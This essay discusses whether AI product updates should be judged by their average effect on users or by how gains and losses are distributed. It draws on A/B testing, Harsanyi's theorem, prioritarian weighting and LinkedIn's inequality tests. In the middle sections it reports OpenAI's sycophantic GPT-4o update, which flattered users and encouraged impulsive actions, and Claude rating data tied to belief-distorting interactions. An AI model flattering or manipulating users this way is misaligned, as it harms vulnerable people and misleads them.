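# Judging AI by its average effect on users or by how the effects are distributed

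## What an average effect does not show

Companies that run chatbots and other AI products change them often, and they usually decide whether to keep a change by comparing averages. In an A/B test, the standard method, a company gives the new version to a random selection of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups on some measure such as ratings, time spent or reported well-being. The difference between the two groups' averages is the average effect of the change, which statisticians call the average treatment effect. A change can have a positive average effect and still leave a small number of people much worse off. People disagree, on both ethical and factual grounds, about how much this should count against the change. Some think the average alone should decide. Others give extra weight to people who are worse off, or limit the harm that anyone may suffer.

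### Two outcomes for each person

The effect of a chatbot update on a user is the difference between the well-being she would have next month with the update and the well-being she would have without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Holland's example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, researchers can observe the child's test score on that programme, but not the score the child would have had on the other.

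The usual way round the problem is to give up on the individual and work with a population. Write Y₁ for a person's outcome with the update and Y₀ for the outcome without it. Then

average of (Y₁ − Y₀) = (average of Y₁) − (average of Y₀).

The left side is the average effect, which is made up of pairs of outcomes that nobody ever sees together. The right side needs only two separate averages, one from users who received the update and one from users who did not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the update arrives, so a later difference between them reflects the update rather than the kind of people who chose it. In Holland's terms, this replaces an effect that is impossible to observe with one that is possible to estimate. However, the calculation leaves out all information about how the individual effects vary.

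### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot company could measure well-being on a scale from 0 to 100, and its users fell into two groups. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Share of users | Well-being without the update | Well-being with the update | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 98% | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| Small group | 2% | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| All users | 100% | 69.40 | 69.98 | +0.58 |

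If 980,000 of a million users gain one point each and the other 20,000 lose twenty points each, the gains total 980,000 points and the losses total 400,000. The average effect is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = +0.58 points per user. A well-run A/B test on enough users would correctly measure an average improvement of about 0.58 points.

The small group has very little effect on that figure. If everyone else gained a point and the update drove every member of the group from 40 to 0, the bottom of the scale, the average effect would still be +0.18. Under those conditions, no harm to these 2% that the scale can measure would make the average negative.

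A different update that raised every user by 0.58 points would produce the same test result. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) makes the same point with two projects that have the same average benefit, although one concentrates its benefits on a few people and the other spreads them evenly.

### Subgroups and the harm rate

Heterogeneous effects are effects that differ in size or direction between people or groups. The obvious way to look for them is to compute the average effect within a group of people who share a characteristic, which gives a subgroup effect. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024) lists age, sex, blood pressure and past trauma as suitable characteristics, all of which a researcher can record before treatment begins. A moderator is a characteristic with which the size of the effect varies. In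 the invented example, starting well-being is a moderator because the subgroup effect is +1 among people who start at 70 and −20 among people who start at 40.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) treats the average effect and subgroup effects as one quantity computed with more or less information about each person. Using no information gives a single number for everybody, while using all the measured characteristics gives the finest average the data can support. Two people with identical measured characteristics may still respond differently, and adding detail makes the effects harder to estimate.

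Differences in effect between groups don't always change the best decision. If the large group gained 1 point and the small group gained 0.2, a company that cared only about the direction of the effect could release the update to everyone. The differences matter to such a company when the update helps one group and harms the other, as in the example. Bi and colleagues add that when a treatment has costs, or must achieve some minimum benefit to be worth having, differences in size alone can change the best choice.

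Subgroup effects are also averages, so they can hide the same differences as the overall average. If the company in the example splits its users by age, and the vulnerable 2% are spread evenly across all ages, every age band shows +0.58. A similar problem arose in a randomised trial of Jobs First, a welfare reform in Connecticut. Jobs First let recipients keep their full benefits while they earned up to the poverty line, but stopped the benefits after 21 months. Economic theory predicted that some women would work more under these rules and others less. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, compared the whole distribution of earnings under the new and old rules. Before the time limit took effect, they found no change at the bottom, higher earnings in the middle and lower earnings at the top. Average effects for the usual subgroups would not have revealed this pattern,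 because responses varied far more within those subgroups than the averages varied between them.

A more direct measure is the harm rate, the share of people whom a change leaves worse off than they would otherwise have been. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) calls it the "fraction negatively affected" and gives the example of an A/B test in which half of the users shown each version click on something. The new version may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have turned every non-clicker into a clicker and vice versa. If a click is the good outcome, the average effect is zero in both cases, but the harm rate is zero in the first and 50% in the second.

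The harm rate in the invented example is 2%. We can know this only because the example gives each person's outcome both with and without AI, which real data never do. Unlike the average effect, the harm rate does not let some people's gains cancel other people's losses, but it ignores the size of those losses, which the average includes. It would still be 2% if the small group fell from 40 to 39.

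### Three meanings of "the average hides harm"

People who complain that an average hides harm may mean quite different things, and evidence for one complaint can be irrelevant to another.

They may mean that some users are badly off to begin with. In the example, 2% of users are at 40 before the update, and this would be true even if the update helped them. Bi and colleagues warn against confusing baseline risk with treatment effect, because a group at high risk of a bad outcome "need not have a different treatment effect". A patient with a poor prognosis may respond to a drug as other patients do. Prevalence figures, which give the share of users who show some condition or sign in a given period, help show how many users are badly off. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic,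 and found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one interaction in 300. That figure, like those OpenAI has published on ChatGPT users in crisis, shows that many vulnerable people use these systems. It does not show whether the systems make them better or worse, and a chatbot that was good at comforting people might well attract more of them.

They may instead mean that the system made some users worse off. This is a causal claim, so it needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) calls people "losers" if their outcome is lower with a treatment than without it. It singles out the case where the losers would have had low outcomes anyway, because the treatment then worsens the position of people who are already badly off. The example is such a case. But an update that took 2% of users from 70 to 50 would harm people who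 had been doing fine, and a company that watched only its most troubled users would miss them.

People who object to an average may mean that the company averaged the wrong thing. Ratings and time spent are easy to collect, but neither measures well-being. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had run a small A/B test that tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the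 update on the basis of the favourable results. The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a change that its maker regards as a mistake within days. Since nobody in this account measured well-being, it does little to show that a small group suffered.

Sharma and colleagues found a related pattern in feedback from Claude users. They looked for interactions with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate when that potential was moderate or severe. In most cases the researchers could measure only the potential for distortion, and the ratings came only from users who chose to give them. Still, if approval and well-being can move in opposite directions, breaking the ratings down by subgroup may not reveal harm. Suppose the small group in the example liked the update and rated it highly while their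 well-being fell from 40 to 20. Every subgroup effect on ratings would then be positive, and detecting the harm would require a measure other than ratings.

### Levels and changes

Even with a perfect measure of well-being, one must still choose whether to look at levels, meaning how well people end up faring, or at changes, meaning who gained and who lost. The two are easy to confuse because in the original example the people who end up lowest are also the people who lost.

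A variant of the example shows how they differ. Suppose a second update raises the 2% of users who start at 40 to 71, while a different 2%, who would have been at 70, fall to 20. The remaining 96% go from 70 to 71, as before.

| | Original update | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Levels without the update | 98% at 70, 2% at 40 | 98% at 70, 2% at 40 |
| Levels with the update | 98% at 71, 2% at 20 | 98% at 71, 2% at 20 |
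| Average effect | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Harm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Effect on people who start at 40 | −20 | +31 |
| Loss to each person harmed | 20 points | 50 points |

Anyone who judges these two updates by users' final well-being must rank them as equals, but someone who judges by how much each user's well-being changed may well rank them differently. An A/B test that recorded only final well-being would give identical results for both, and only a record of users' starting well-being could distinguish them. The Connecticut trial has the same limitation. Bitler and colleagues could show that earnings near the top of the distribution were lower under the new rules, but not which women lost, since people may have changed places within the distribution.

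Economists have argued over the same choice in how to measure growth. The common method compares incomes at each rank before and after a given period. For instance, it compares the poorest tenth then with the poorest tenth now, even though these may be different people. In *Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, Bourguignon (2011) objects that this treats final income as the only thing that matters. Bourguignon argues that the "status quo matters", and that a judgement of social welfare should consider people's initial incomes as well as their final ones.

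In statistics, the dispute is about how to score a decision. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, contrast a standard score, which depends only on the actual outcome, with a counterfactual score, which also depends on what would have happened under the alternative. If a doctor treats a patient who then survives, the standard score is the same whether the treatment saved the patient or was unnecessary. A counterfactual score can distinguish these cases, and it can also count killing a patient as worse than failing to save one. An ordinary A/B test uses a standard score. Koch and Imai cite a constructed case in which the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients is the same for men and women, although the treatment is safe for women and harmful for men. An A/B test would not detect this difference in safety.

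However, judging each change by whether it helps at least as many people as it harms can lead to a worse result for most of them. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three options for tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. It ranks the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects), and all three options have the same average rank, 3.5. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. A clinic that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and leave most patients worse off than at the start.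 Comparing averages cannot produce this kind of cycle. The result matters for software because companies tend to test each version against the previous one. It does not rule out judging options by how they change individual outcomes, though, because Koch and Imai report a proof, in a companion paper, that preferences based on counterfactual scores can be coherent if the score considers all the available options together.

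The plain average effect is the same whether we compare people's average levels of well-being or average their individual changes, because the average change equals the change in the average. The choice matters once we give some people's well-being, or some people's losses, more weight than others'.

### Who the small group might be

Discussions of AI products repeatedly suggest heavy users, adolescents and people in crisis as candidates for the small group. Heavy users spend unusually long with a system. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links more chatbot use to lower well-being at a later survey, but this association does not establish which caused the other. Adolescents vary more than the label suggests. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some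 adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. People in crisis are going through an acute episode such as suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania.

Minors, people in crisis and heavy users are overlapping groups, and a suicidal fifteen-year-old who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day belongs to all three. The groups differ in when their members can be identified. A user is already a minor or an adult before the first conversation, even if the company has not verified their age. A crisis may begin before a person opens the app or months afterwards, and the company usually has to infer it from what the person writes. Heavy use can be observed only over time. If an update turns light users into heavy ones, heavy use is partly a result of the update and cannot be treated as a characteristic users had before it.

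## The case for judging by the average

The utilitarian criterion ranks options by total well-being, which is the same as ranking them by the average when the number of users is fixed. A utilitarian who trusted the figures in the invented example would release the update, even though it drops 2% of users from 40 to 20.

Judging by the average is appealing partly because it counts a point of well-being the same whoever receives it. But someone could care equally about every user and still refuse to add their gains and losses together, so the adding needs a separate argument. The early utilitarians hardly gave one. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes Jeremy Bentham's instruction to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for each person and "take the balance", and finds no justification there for the summing. The economist John Harsanyi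 supplied one in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about prospects, meaning options that give particular chances of particular outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state it with three conditions:

1. Each person's good follows expected utility theory. We can give her possible outcomes utility numbers so that one prospect is better for her than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. (To get the expected utility, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results.)
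2. The overall ranking of prospects, from a moral point of view, follows expected utility theory too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This condition is called ex-ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how the uncertainty will turn out.

If all three conditions hold, we can choose a utility scale for each person so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when the sum of everyone's expected utilities is higher under it.

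The first condition gives each user a numerical utility scale. If a month at 55 is exactly as good for a user as an even chance of 40 or 70, then the utility of 55 is halfway between the utilities of 40 and 70 for her. The third condition makes the overall ranking depend only on how good the prospects are for individuals. Together, the second and third conditions require adding users' utilities, as a case with two users and a coin toss shows.

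| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | Both users at 70 | Both users at 40 |
| Prospect B | First user at 70, second at 40 | First user at 40, second at 70 |

Each user has an even chance of 70 or 40 under either prospect, so the two prospects are equally good for both of them. By ex-ante Pareto they are equally good overall. Write V for the overall value of an outcome. Since the overall ranking follows expected utility theory,

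½V(70, 70) + ½V(40, 40) = ½V(70, 40) + ½V(40, 70).

The fourth condition is impartiality, which means it makes no difference which user has which level. With this condition added, V(70, 40) equals V(40, 70), and both are halfway between V(40, 40) and V(70, 70). Raising one user from 40 to 70 therefore adds the same value whether the other user is at 40 or at 70. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend this kind of reasoning to other outcomes and larger populations.

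Anyone who values equality for its own sake will want to reject the argument's first step. The two users always end up equally well off under Prospect A and never do under Prospect B, so an egalitarian prefers A. Greaves notes that belief in the intrinsic value of equality is a principled reason to reject ex-ante Pareto. The utilitarian can reply that A is better for neither user. I think the theorem's main contribution to the dispute is to show that someone who cares about distribution in itself must sometimes prefer a prospect that is better for no one.

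### From utility to well-being

According to the theorem, we should add utilities, which come from comparisons between gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure well-being. The two-user case doesn't imply that a rise from 40 to 50 is worth the same as a rise from 70 to 80. If utility rises faster at low levels of well-being, adding utilities gives extra weight to people who are worse off, which is the prioritarian criterion.

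A utilitarian needs a further premise to reach the plain average of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it Bernoulli's Hypothesis, and it holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. A certain score of 50 is then no better for someone than a coin toss between 0 and 100, though most people would surely take the 50. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the premise looks implausible at first, but they defend it indirectly. They argue that the theorem and impartiality together require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and that risk neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical, but symmetry is a weak reason to accept the coin toss.

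Greaves has a better defence, and calls the dispute with Sen "a semantic storm in a teacup". Before decision theory, the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity, just as "twice the size" of a box could mean twice its height or twice its volume. Utility gives the word a definite meaning, and on that meaning the sum of utilities is the sum of well-being.

This defence upholds the theorem, but it gives less support to a company that relies on a questionnaire. A score from 0 to 100 records people's answers, and equal steps in the score need not be equal steps in utility. The theorem supports averaging the scores only when those steps are equal in utility.

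### Not knowing which user one will be

Harsanyi's other well-known argument asks what a person would choose for a society if she had the same chance of occupying each position in it. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, treats such a choice as a moral judgement, because self-interest cannot bias it. With n people, she has a probability of 1/n of being each of them. Her expected utility is

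(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) ÷ n,

which is the average utility of the population.

In the running example, she has a 98% chance of being in the large group and a 2% chance of being in the small group. If each point on the scale represents the same amount of utility, her expected score is 69.40 without the update and 69.98 with it, so she chooses the update. She must imagine having each person's tastes and background, rather than keep her own in that person's situation. For example, a cheerful engineer can't imagine being in the small group just by picturing herself using the chatbot at three in the morning.

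She might dread landing in the small group more than these figures suggest, but Harsanyi argues that utilities already include such feelings. In his example, a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the stake, but his willingness to bet shows that winning matters to him about a thousand times as much as losing $5. Similarly, if a fully informed person would refuse a 2% risk of falling from 40 to 20 in return for a likely gain of one point, the fall would reduce her utility by more than 20 times what an ordinary one-point gain would add. An update that offered people this gamble would raise the average score but might lower the average utility.

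The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the "veil of ignorance", to argue for attending to whoever is worst off. Harsanyi thought this conclusion rested on an irrational rule for choosing under uncertainty.

### The theorem in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have used the theorem to decide what a system should aim at when people want different things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes, and later criticises, the argument that if the theorem's conditions hold, the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the utility functions of the people it serves. In *The Sign Estimator* (2025), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias cite the theorem when they make users' average utility the target for training a language model. They note that their utilities describe definite outcomes, whereas the theorem's describe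 lotteries. This matters because a large utility gap between two answers in their model means that a user reliably picks one over the other, and someone might reliably pick the tidier of two answers while caring very little about the difference between them.

The theorem also does not determine how much each person counts. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless people's utilities share a meaningful scale. Harsanyi thought we could compare people's utilities by imagining ourselves in their place, as a family does when it decides who most needs the last of the food, but a company with a million users can do this only crudely.

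Another difficulty is disagreement about the facts. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to combining an AI system's objectives, warns that the theorem fails when people assign different probabilities to the same events. If a company thinks a new companion character will harm one user in a million, and users think it will harm one in a hundred, they are judging different prospects.

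*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about the goals of a future AI, argues that a designer who wants to add a term for equality should drop the term and keep the axioms. Intuitions about sharing out goods can mislead us about utility, as the post says, since a meal already brings more utility to a hungry person than to a full one. But a designer who is more confident that Prospect A is better than Prospect B than she is in ex-ante Pareto can reasonably give up the axiom instead.

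### Gains and losses over many decisions

A more everyday defence of averages applies to a long series of decisions. A company releases many updates, and a user who loses from one may gain from the next. If the company always picks the option with the higher average, nearly everyone should come out ahead eventually. The economist John Hicks made this kind of argument in 1941 for economic reforms that don't compensate the people who lose from them.

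Gains and losses can even out across repeated updates, but slowly. If the company releases an update every month, and each one affects well-being for that month only, a new random 2% of users might lose 20 points each time while everyone else gains one. After 20 updates, about a third of users will have lost at least once. Those who lost exactly once will be one point behind, with 19 gains of one point and one loss of 20. About 5% of users will be behind after 100 updates, and about 0.1% after 300 updates, or 25 years.

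Now suppose the same 2% lose every time.

| After 100 updates | New random losers each time | Same losers each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average total effect per user | +58 | +58 |
| Share of users who are behind | About 5% | 2% |
| Typical total loss among them | 5 points | 2,000 points |

The averages are identical. When the same people always lose, fewer people end up behind, but each of them has lost 20 points a month for more than eight years.

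The argument wrongly assumes that users who lose from one update are no more likely than others to lose from the next. In the running example, the people who lose are those who started at 40, and a second update of the same kind would probably harm them again. A company that chooses every update with the same test will also keep missing whatever the test misses. And a user who dies after the third update never receives the gains from the remaining ninety-seven.

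Releasing an update is much easier to justify when its losses fall at random. If the points track utility, each update is then a good bet for every user, so ex-ante Pareto supports it without adding up gains and losses across people. When everyone can predict who will lose, the update is a bad bet for those users, and the case for release depends entirely on letting other people's gains outweigh their losses.

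### How much the small group would have to lose

In the running example, the large group adds 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 points to the average. To cancel this, each member of the small group would have to lose 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49 points. They start at 40 on a scale that stops at zero, so they cannot lose that much, and the update is better by the average however badly they fare.

The break-even loss rises quickly as the harmed group shrinks. If everyone else gains one point, it equals the share of users who gain divided by the share who lose.

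| Share of users harmed | Loss per person that brings the average to zero |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 points |
| 5% | 19 points |
| 2% | 49 points |
| 1% | 99 points |
| 0.1% | 999 points |

Once the group is smaller than about 1%, no loss that a 100-point scale can record will outweigh a one-point gain for everybody else.

A utilitarian can accept the arithmetic but object to the scale, because zero is the lowest answer the questionnaire allows and people can end up in states worse than that. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain how to use gambles to extend a utility scale below its original minimum. Suppose a person is indifferent between zero for certain and a gamble with an 8% chance of 100 and a 92% chance of some terrible state. That state scores about −9, which is 49 points below 40. If the small group ended up worse off than that, the average would be negative.

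The scale also covers only one month, while death and lasting illness take away years. Someone who would have lived another 40 years at a level of 40 loses 480 × 40 = 19,200 monthly points by dying. Among a million users, the original update produces a net gain of 580,000 points in a month, so the losses would exceed the gains if 31 members of the small group died instead of falling to 20. This assumes that months of well-being add up and that everyone else's gains and losses vanish after a month. If those gains and losses lasted a year, it would take about 370 deaths to outweigh the net gain.

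The reply answers the complaint that averages cannot register catastrophe, but it also commits the utilitarian to releasing the update if the number of deaths is 30. People who find that unacceptable object to adding up benefits and harms across people, so a better scale for measuring harm won't satisfy them.

### Averaging the wrong thing

Utilitarians can fairly say that most of the averages companies compute have little to do with utilitarianism. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update gave favourable results, but it measured ratings and use, and a utilitarian has no reason to defend a decision based on either. Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour reveals, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. He counted only the true ones. A user in a manic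 episode who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises her plan to quit her job reveals a manifest preference, which may not be her true one. A company could abuse this distinction by claiming to know its users' true preferences better than they do, but Harsanyi insisted that the final standard must come from the person's own preferences.

Even data on what people want can produce the wrong average. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70% of users slightly prefer a new option, with a utility of +1, and 30% strongly dislike it. If the dislike is −20, average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3. The standard way of learning from users' choices between pairs of options still scores the new option as an improvement, because it discounts strong preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) relates this method to an old voting rule.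 The 30% would do better if the company actually maximised average utility.

Measuring the right thing does not remove the problem in the running example, however, where the company already measures well-being itself.

Ignoring averages also leaves some people worse off. If the company cancels the update to protect 20,000 people, 980,000 others miss an average gain of one point each. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued against letting many small benefits add up to outweigh a grave harm to one person, but the benefits here may not all be small. An average gain of one point could mean that everyone in the larger group feels very slightly better, or that 19,600 people gain 50 points each and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, cancelling the update would deny large benefits to almost as many people as it protected. Anyone who checks an average for concentrated harm should also check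 for concentrated benefit.

A utilitarian does not have to repeat this calculation for every update. Harsanyi preferred to apply the criterion to general rules and follow those that would do the most good if everyone followed them. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, similarly recommends firm everyday principles, chosen by careful utilitarian thinking, because people judge individual cases badly. A company might therefore refuse to release any update that encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, whatever its test results, reasoning that this policy leads to better averages over time than trusting each test. This reasoning protects those users only as long as the policy has that effect.

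### The separateness of persons

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because she receives both the pain and the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as though its members were parts of one person. In the running example, some people lose 20 points and get no larger gain in return. A large group of other people gain one point each, but they cannot hand over their improved mood as compensation.

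The same objection can be made to the argument from ignorance. Someone who might turn out to be anyone treats the small group's loss as a risk she takes in exchange for a likely benefit. But once the update is out, the benefit and the loss go to different people, and those in the small group never had the 98% chance that made the trade attractive.

Utilitarians reply that their theory starts from separate individuals. Ex-ante Pareto makes the overall ranking depend on what is good for each person, and Harsanyi introduced it to exclude the supposed interests of a state or culture beyond those of its members. Utilitarians add that every policy burdens some people for the sake of others. Cancelling the update would leave the large group worse off than releasing it, and the members of that group are separate individuals too. On this view, a company takes everyone seriously by counting equal gains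 and losses equally.

I find this reply convincing against the charge that utilitarians forget that people are distinct, but less convincing as a defence of adding up people's claims, since a company can compare claims without summing them. It could ask whether anyone in the large group stands to lose as much from cancelling the update as a member of the small group stands to lose from its release. The remaining disagreement is over whether an uncompensated loss should count for more than its size. Utilitarians say it should not, and the theorem supports them only if we accept ex-ante Pareto for users whose prospects differ this much.

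## The case for giving more weight to users who are worse off

The prioritarian criterion adds up gains and losses across users, but counts a point of well-being for more the worse off its recipient is. In the invented example, an update raises 98% of users from 70 to 71 and drops the other 2% from 40 to 20. The small group's losses come to fewer points than the large group's gains, but may outweigh them under this criterion.

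### Priority and equality

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1991) gives the standard statement of this view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit calls the "Priority View": "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Parfit begins with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap, and can move either to a city, where the handicapped child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The suburb would benefit the healthy child more than the city would benefit the other. A utilitarian parent would therefore choose the suburb, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the child who is worse off.

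An egalitarian can defend Nagel's answer by saying that the gap between the children is bad in itself. Prioritarians instead care about how badly off the second child is, and they would care just as much if he had no sibling. Parfit compares this to climbers high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were standing lower down.

The two views disagree when a change closes a gap by hurting people who are better off. Suppose an update left the small group at 40 and lowered everyone else to 40. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must call this an improvement in one respect, though it helps no one and makes 98% of users much worse off. Parfit named this the Levelling Down Objection. Egalitarians can answer that the update is still far worse overall, because they care about well-being too, and Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, conceded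 that the objection is not decisive. Prioritarians don't have to answer it, since on their view the update is not an improvement in any respect.

Parfit stipulates that each point on the scale is an equal benefit whoever receives it, and claims that equal benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off. Priority is therefore also different from the point that £100 helps a poor person more than a rich one. Utilitarians already favour giving the £100 to the poor person, because she benefits more.

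### The weighted formula

To apply the view to the example, we need exact weights. A common method replaces each user's well-being, w, with

w^(1−e) ÷ (1−e)

and adds up the results over all users. At e = 1 this would mean dividing by zero, so the natural logarithm of w takes its place. The number e sets the degree of priority. When e is zero, the formula gives total well-being, which is the utilitarian criterion. When e is higher, an extra point counts in proportion to 1 ÷ w^e. At e = 1, a point for a user at 20 counts 3.5 times as much as a point for a user at 70, and at e = 2 it counts about 12 times as much.

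| e | Large group's contribution | Small group's contribution | Change per user | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.98 | −0.40 | +0.58 | Passes |
| 0.5 | +0.11672 | −0.07410 | +0.04262 | Passes |
| 1 | +0.01390 | −0.01386 | +0.00004 | Almost exactly a tie |
| 2 | +0.000197 | −0.000500 | −0.000303 | Fails |

The units change with e, so we can compare figures within a row but not between rows. At e = 1 the formula compares proportional changes. Well-being halves for 2% of users and rises by about 1.4% for the other 98%, and the two effects almost cancel. The update fails once e reaches about 1.003.

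For any e above zero, the formula satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. Under this principle, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement if the total stays the same and the amount moved is smaller than the gap between them. Suppose we move 5 points from a user at 70 to a user at 40, leaving them at 65 and 45. At e = 1 we can compare the two situations by multiplying the levels, and 65 × 45 = 2,925 is higher than 70 × 40 = 2,800. A utilitarian is indifferent, since the total is 110 either way.

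The principle does not rank options with different totals of well-being, and few software updates leave the total unchanged. To rank those options, we need a value of e, which determines how much total well-being we would give up for a more equal distribution. At e = 1, we compare options by multiplying the users' levels of well-being. Two users at 53 (53 × 53 = 2,809) are therefore better than one at 70 and one at 40 (70 × 40 = 2,800), but two users at 52 (52 × 52 = 2,704) are worse.

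Unlike an average, the formula also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. If the company relabelled its scale to run from 10 to 110, adding ten points to every score, the near-tie at e = 1 would become a clear pass, while subtracting ten points would make the update fail. When e is 1 or more, a fall to zero counts as infinitely bad, so one user with the lowest possible questionnaire score could outweigh any benefit to everyone else.

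Extra weight fixes one problem with the plain average, which stays positive in this example however badly the small group fares. At e = 0.5, the update fails if the small group falls below about 11.6. But very small groups still get little protection. If only 0.1% of users fell from 40 to 20 and everyone else rose from 70 to 71, the update would pass even at e = 4. Parfit accepted this kind of result because, on the priority view, large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh benefits to worse-off people.

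### When only the worst off count

As e rises without limit, the formula approaches the max-min criterion, which ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off user. The update fails this test because the lowest level drops from 40 to 20. It would fail just as badly if everyone else rose from 70 to 100, or if the small group contained only one person.

Max-min can also favor changes that hardly anyone would want. If an update raised the small group from 40 to 41 and lowered everyone else from 70 to 42, it would pass because the lowest level rose by one point. A prioritarian with a moderate e would reject it.

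When max-min is applied to individuals instead of groups, it may not favor either of two options. Among a million users, somebody is probably already at zero because of a bereavement or illness unrelated to the chatbot. If that person stays at zero under both options, the options tie, whatever happens to the other 999,999 users.

### Who should choose e

Parfit did not propose a value for e, and thought we must use our judgement about how much priority to give. But a company needs a number, and one way to find it is to ask people to make trade-offs. *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes an exercise from LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The participant imagines running a company that expects a million user sessions a week, 95% of them from the more active half of its users. Her engineers can lower that share to 70%, but only by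 losing some sessions. The smallest weekly total she would accept determines her e.

By this formula, someone who would accept no fewer than 910,000 sessions has an e of about 0.2. A minimum of 750,000 implies an e of about 0.5, and a minimum of 476,000 implies 1. So only someone willing to lose more than half the company's traffic would have an e high enough to make the chatbot update a tie. This comparison is unfair to the small group, because losing a session is not comparable to losing well-being. The exercise also mixes two reasons for preferring an even split that Parfit kept apart. Someone may prefer it because a tenth session is worth less to a user than a first, which is a reason a utilitarian would share. If the company then applied their e to well-being scores, it would wrongly count that reason as priority for the worse off.

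The executive in the exercise also has a stake in the answer. When results are as close as in the example, a company could choose e after seeing the data to get the decision it wanted, using 0.9 to release the update or 1.1 to cancel it. Choosing e before the test would prevent this. A company could also publish the break-even value of e and let outsiders decide whether they give more or less weight to the worst off than that value implies.

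### LinkedIn's inequality tests

LinkedIn used e in the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. To calculate it, we first find the level which, if every user had it, would give the same weighted total as the actual distribution. The index is the proportion by which this equal level falls short of the average:

A = 1 − (equal level ÷ average).

In the running example at e = 1, the equal level is 69.22 with or without the update. The update raises the average from 69.40 to 69.98, but it also raises the index from about 0.003 to 0.011, which cancels the gain.

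The index gives a prioritarian ranking only when it is combined with the average in this way. By itself it measures only inequality, and it would drop to zero, its best possible value, if every user fell to 40. A company that tried to minimise the index alone would be levelling down.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues calculated the index separately for the treatment and control groups in LinkedIn's A/B tests and checked whether the difference was statistically significant. They also estimated the effect on inequality across the whole site, because an experiment limited to fairly active members might narrow the gaps among them while leaving the least active members further behind. They applied the method to every experiment LinkedIn had run over the previous year, thousands in all, and met monthly to discuss those with the largest effects on inequality.

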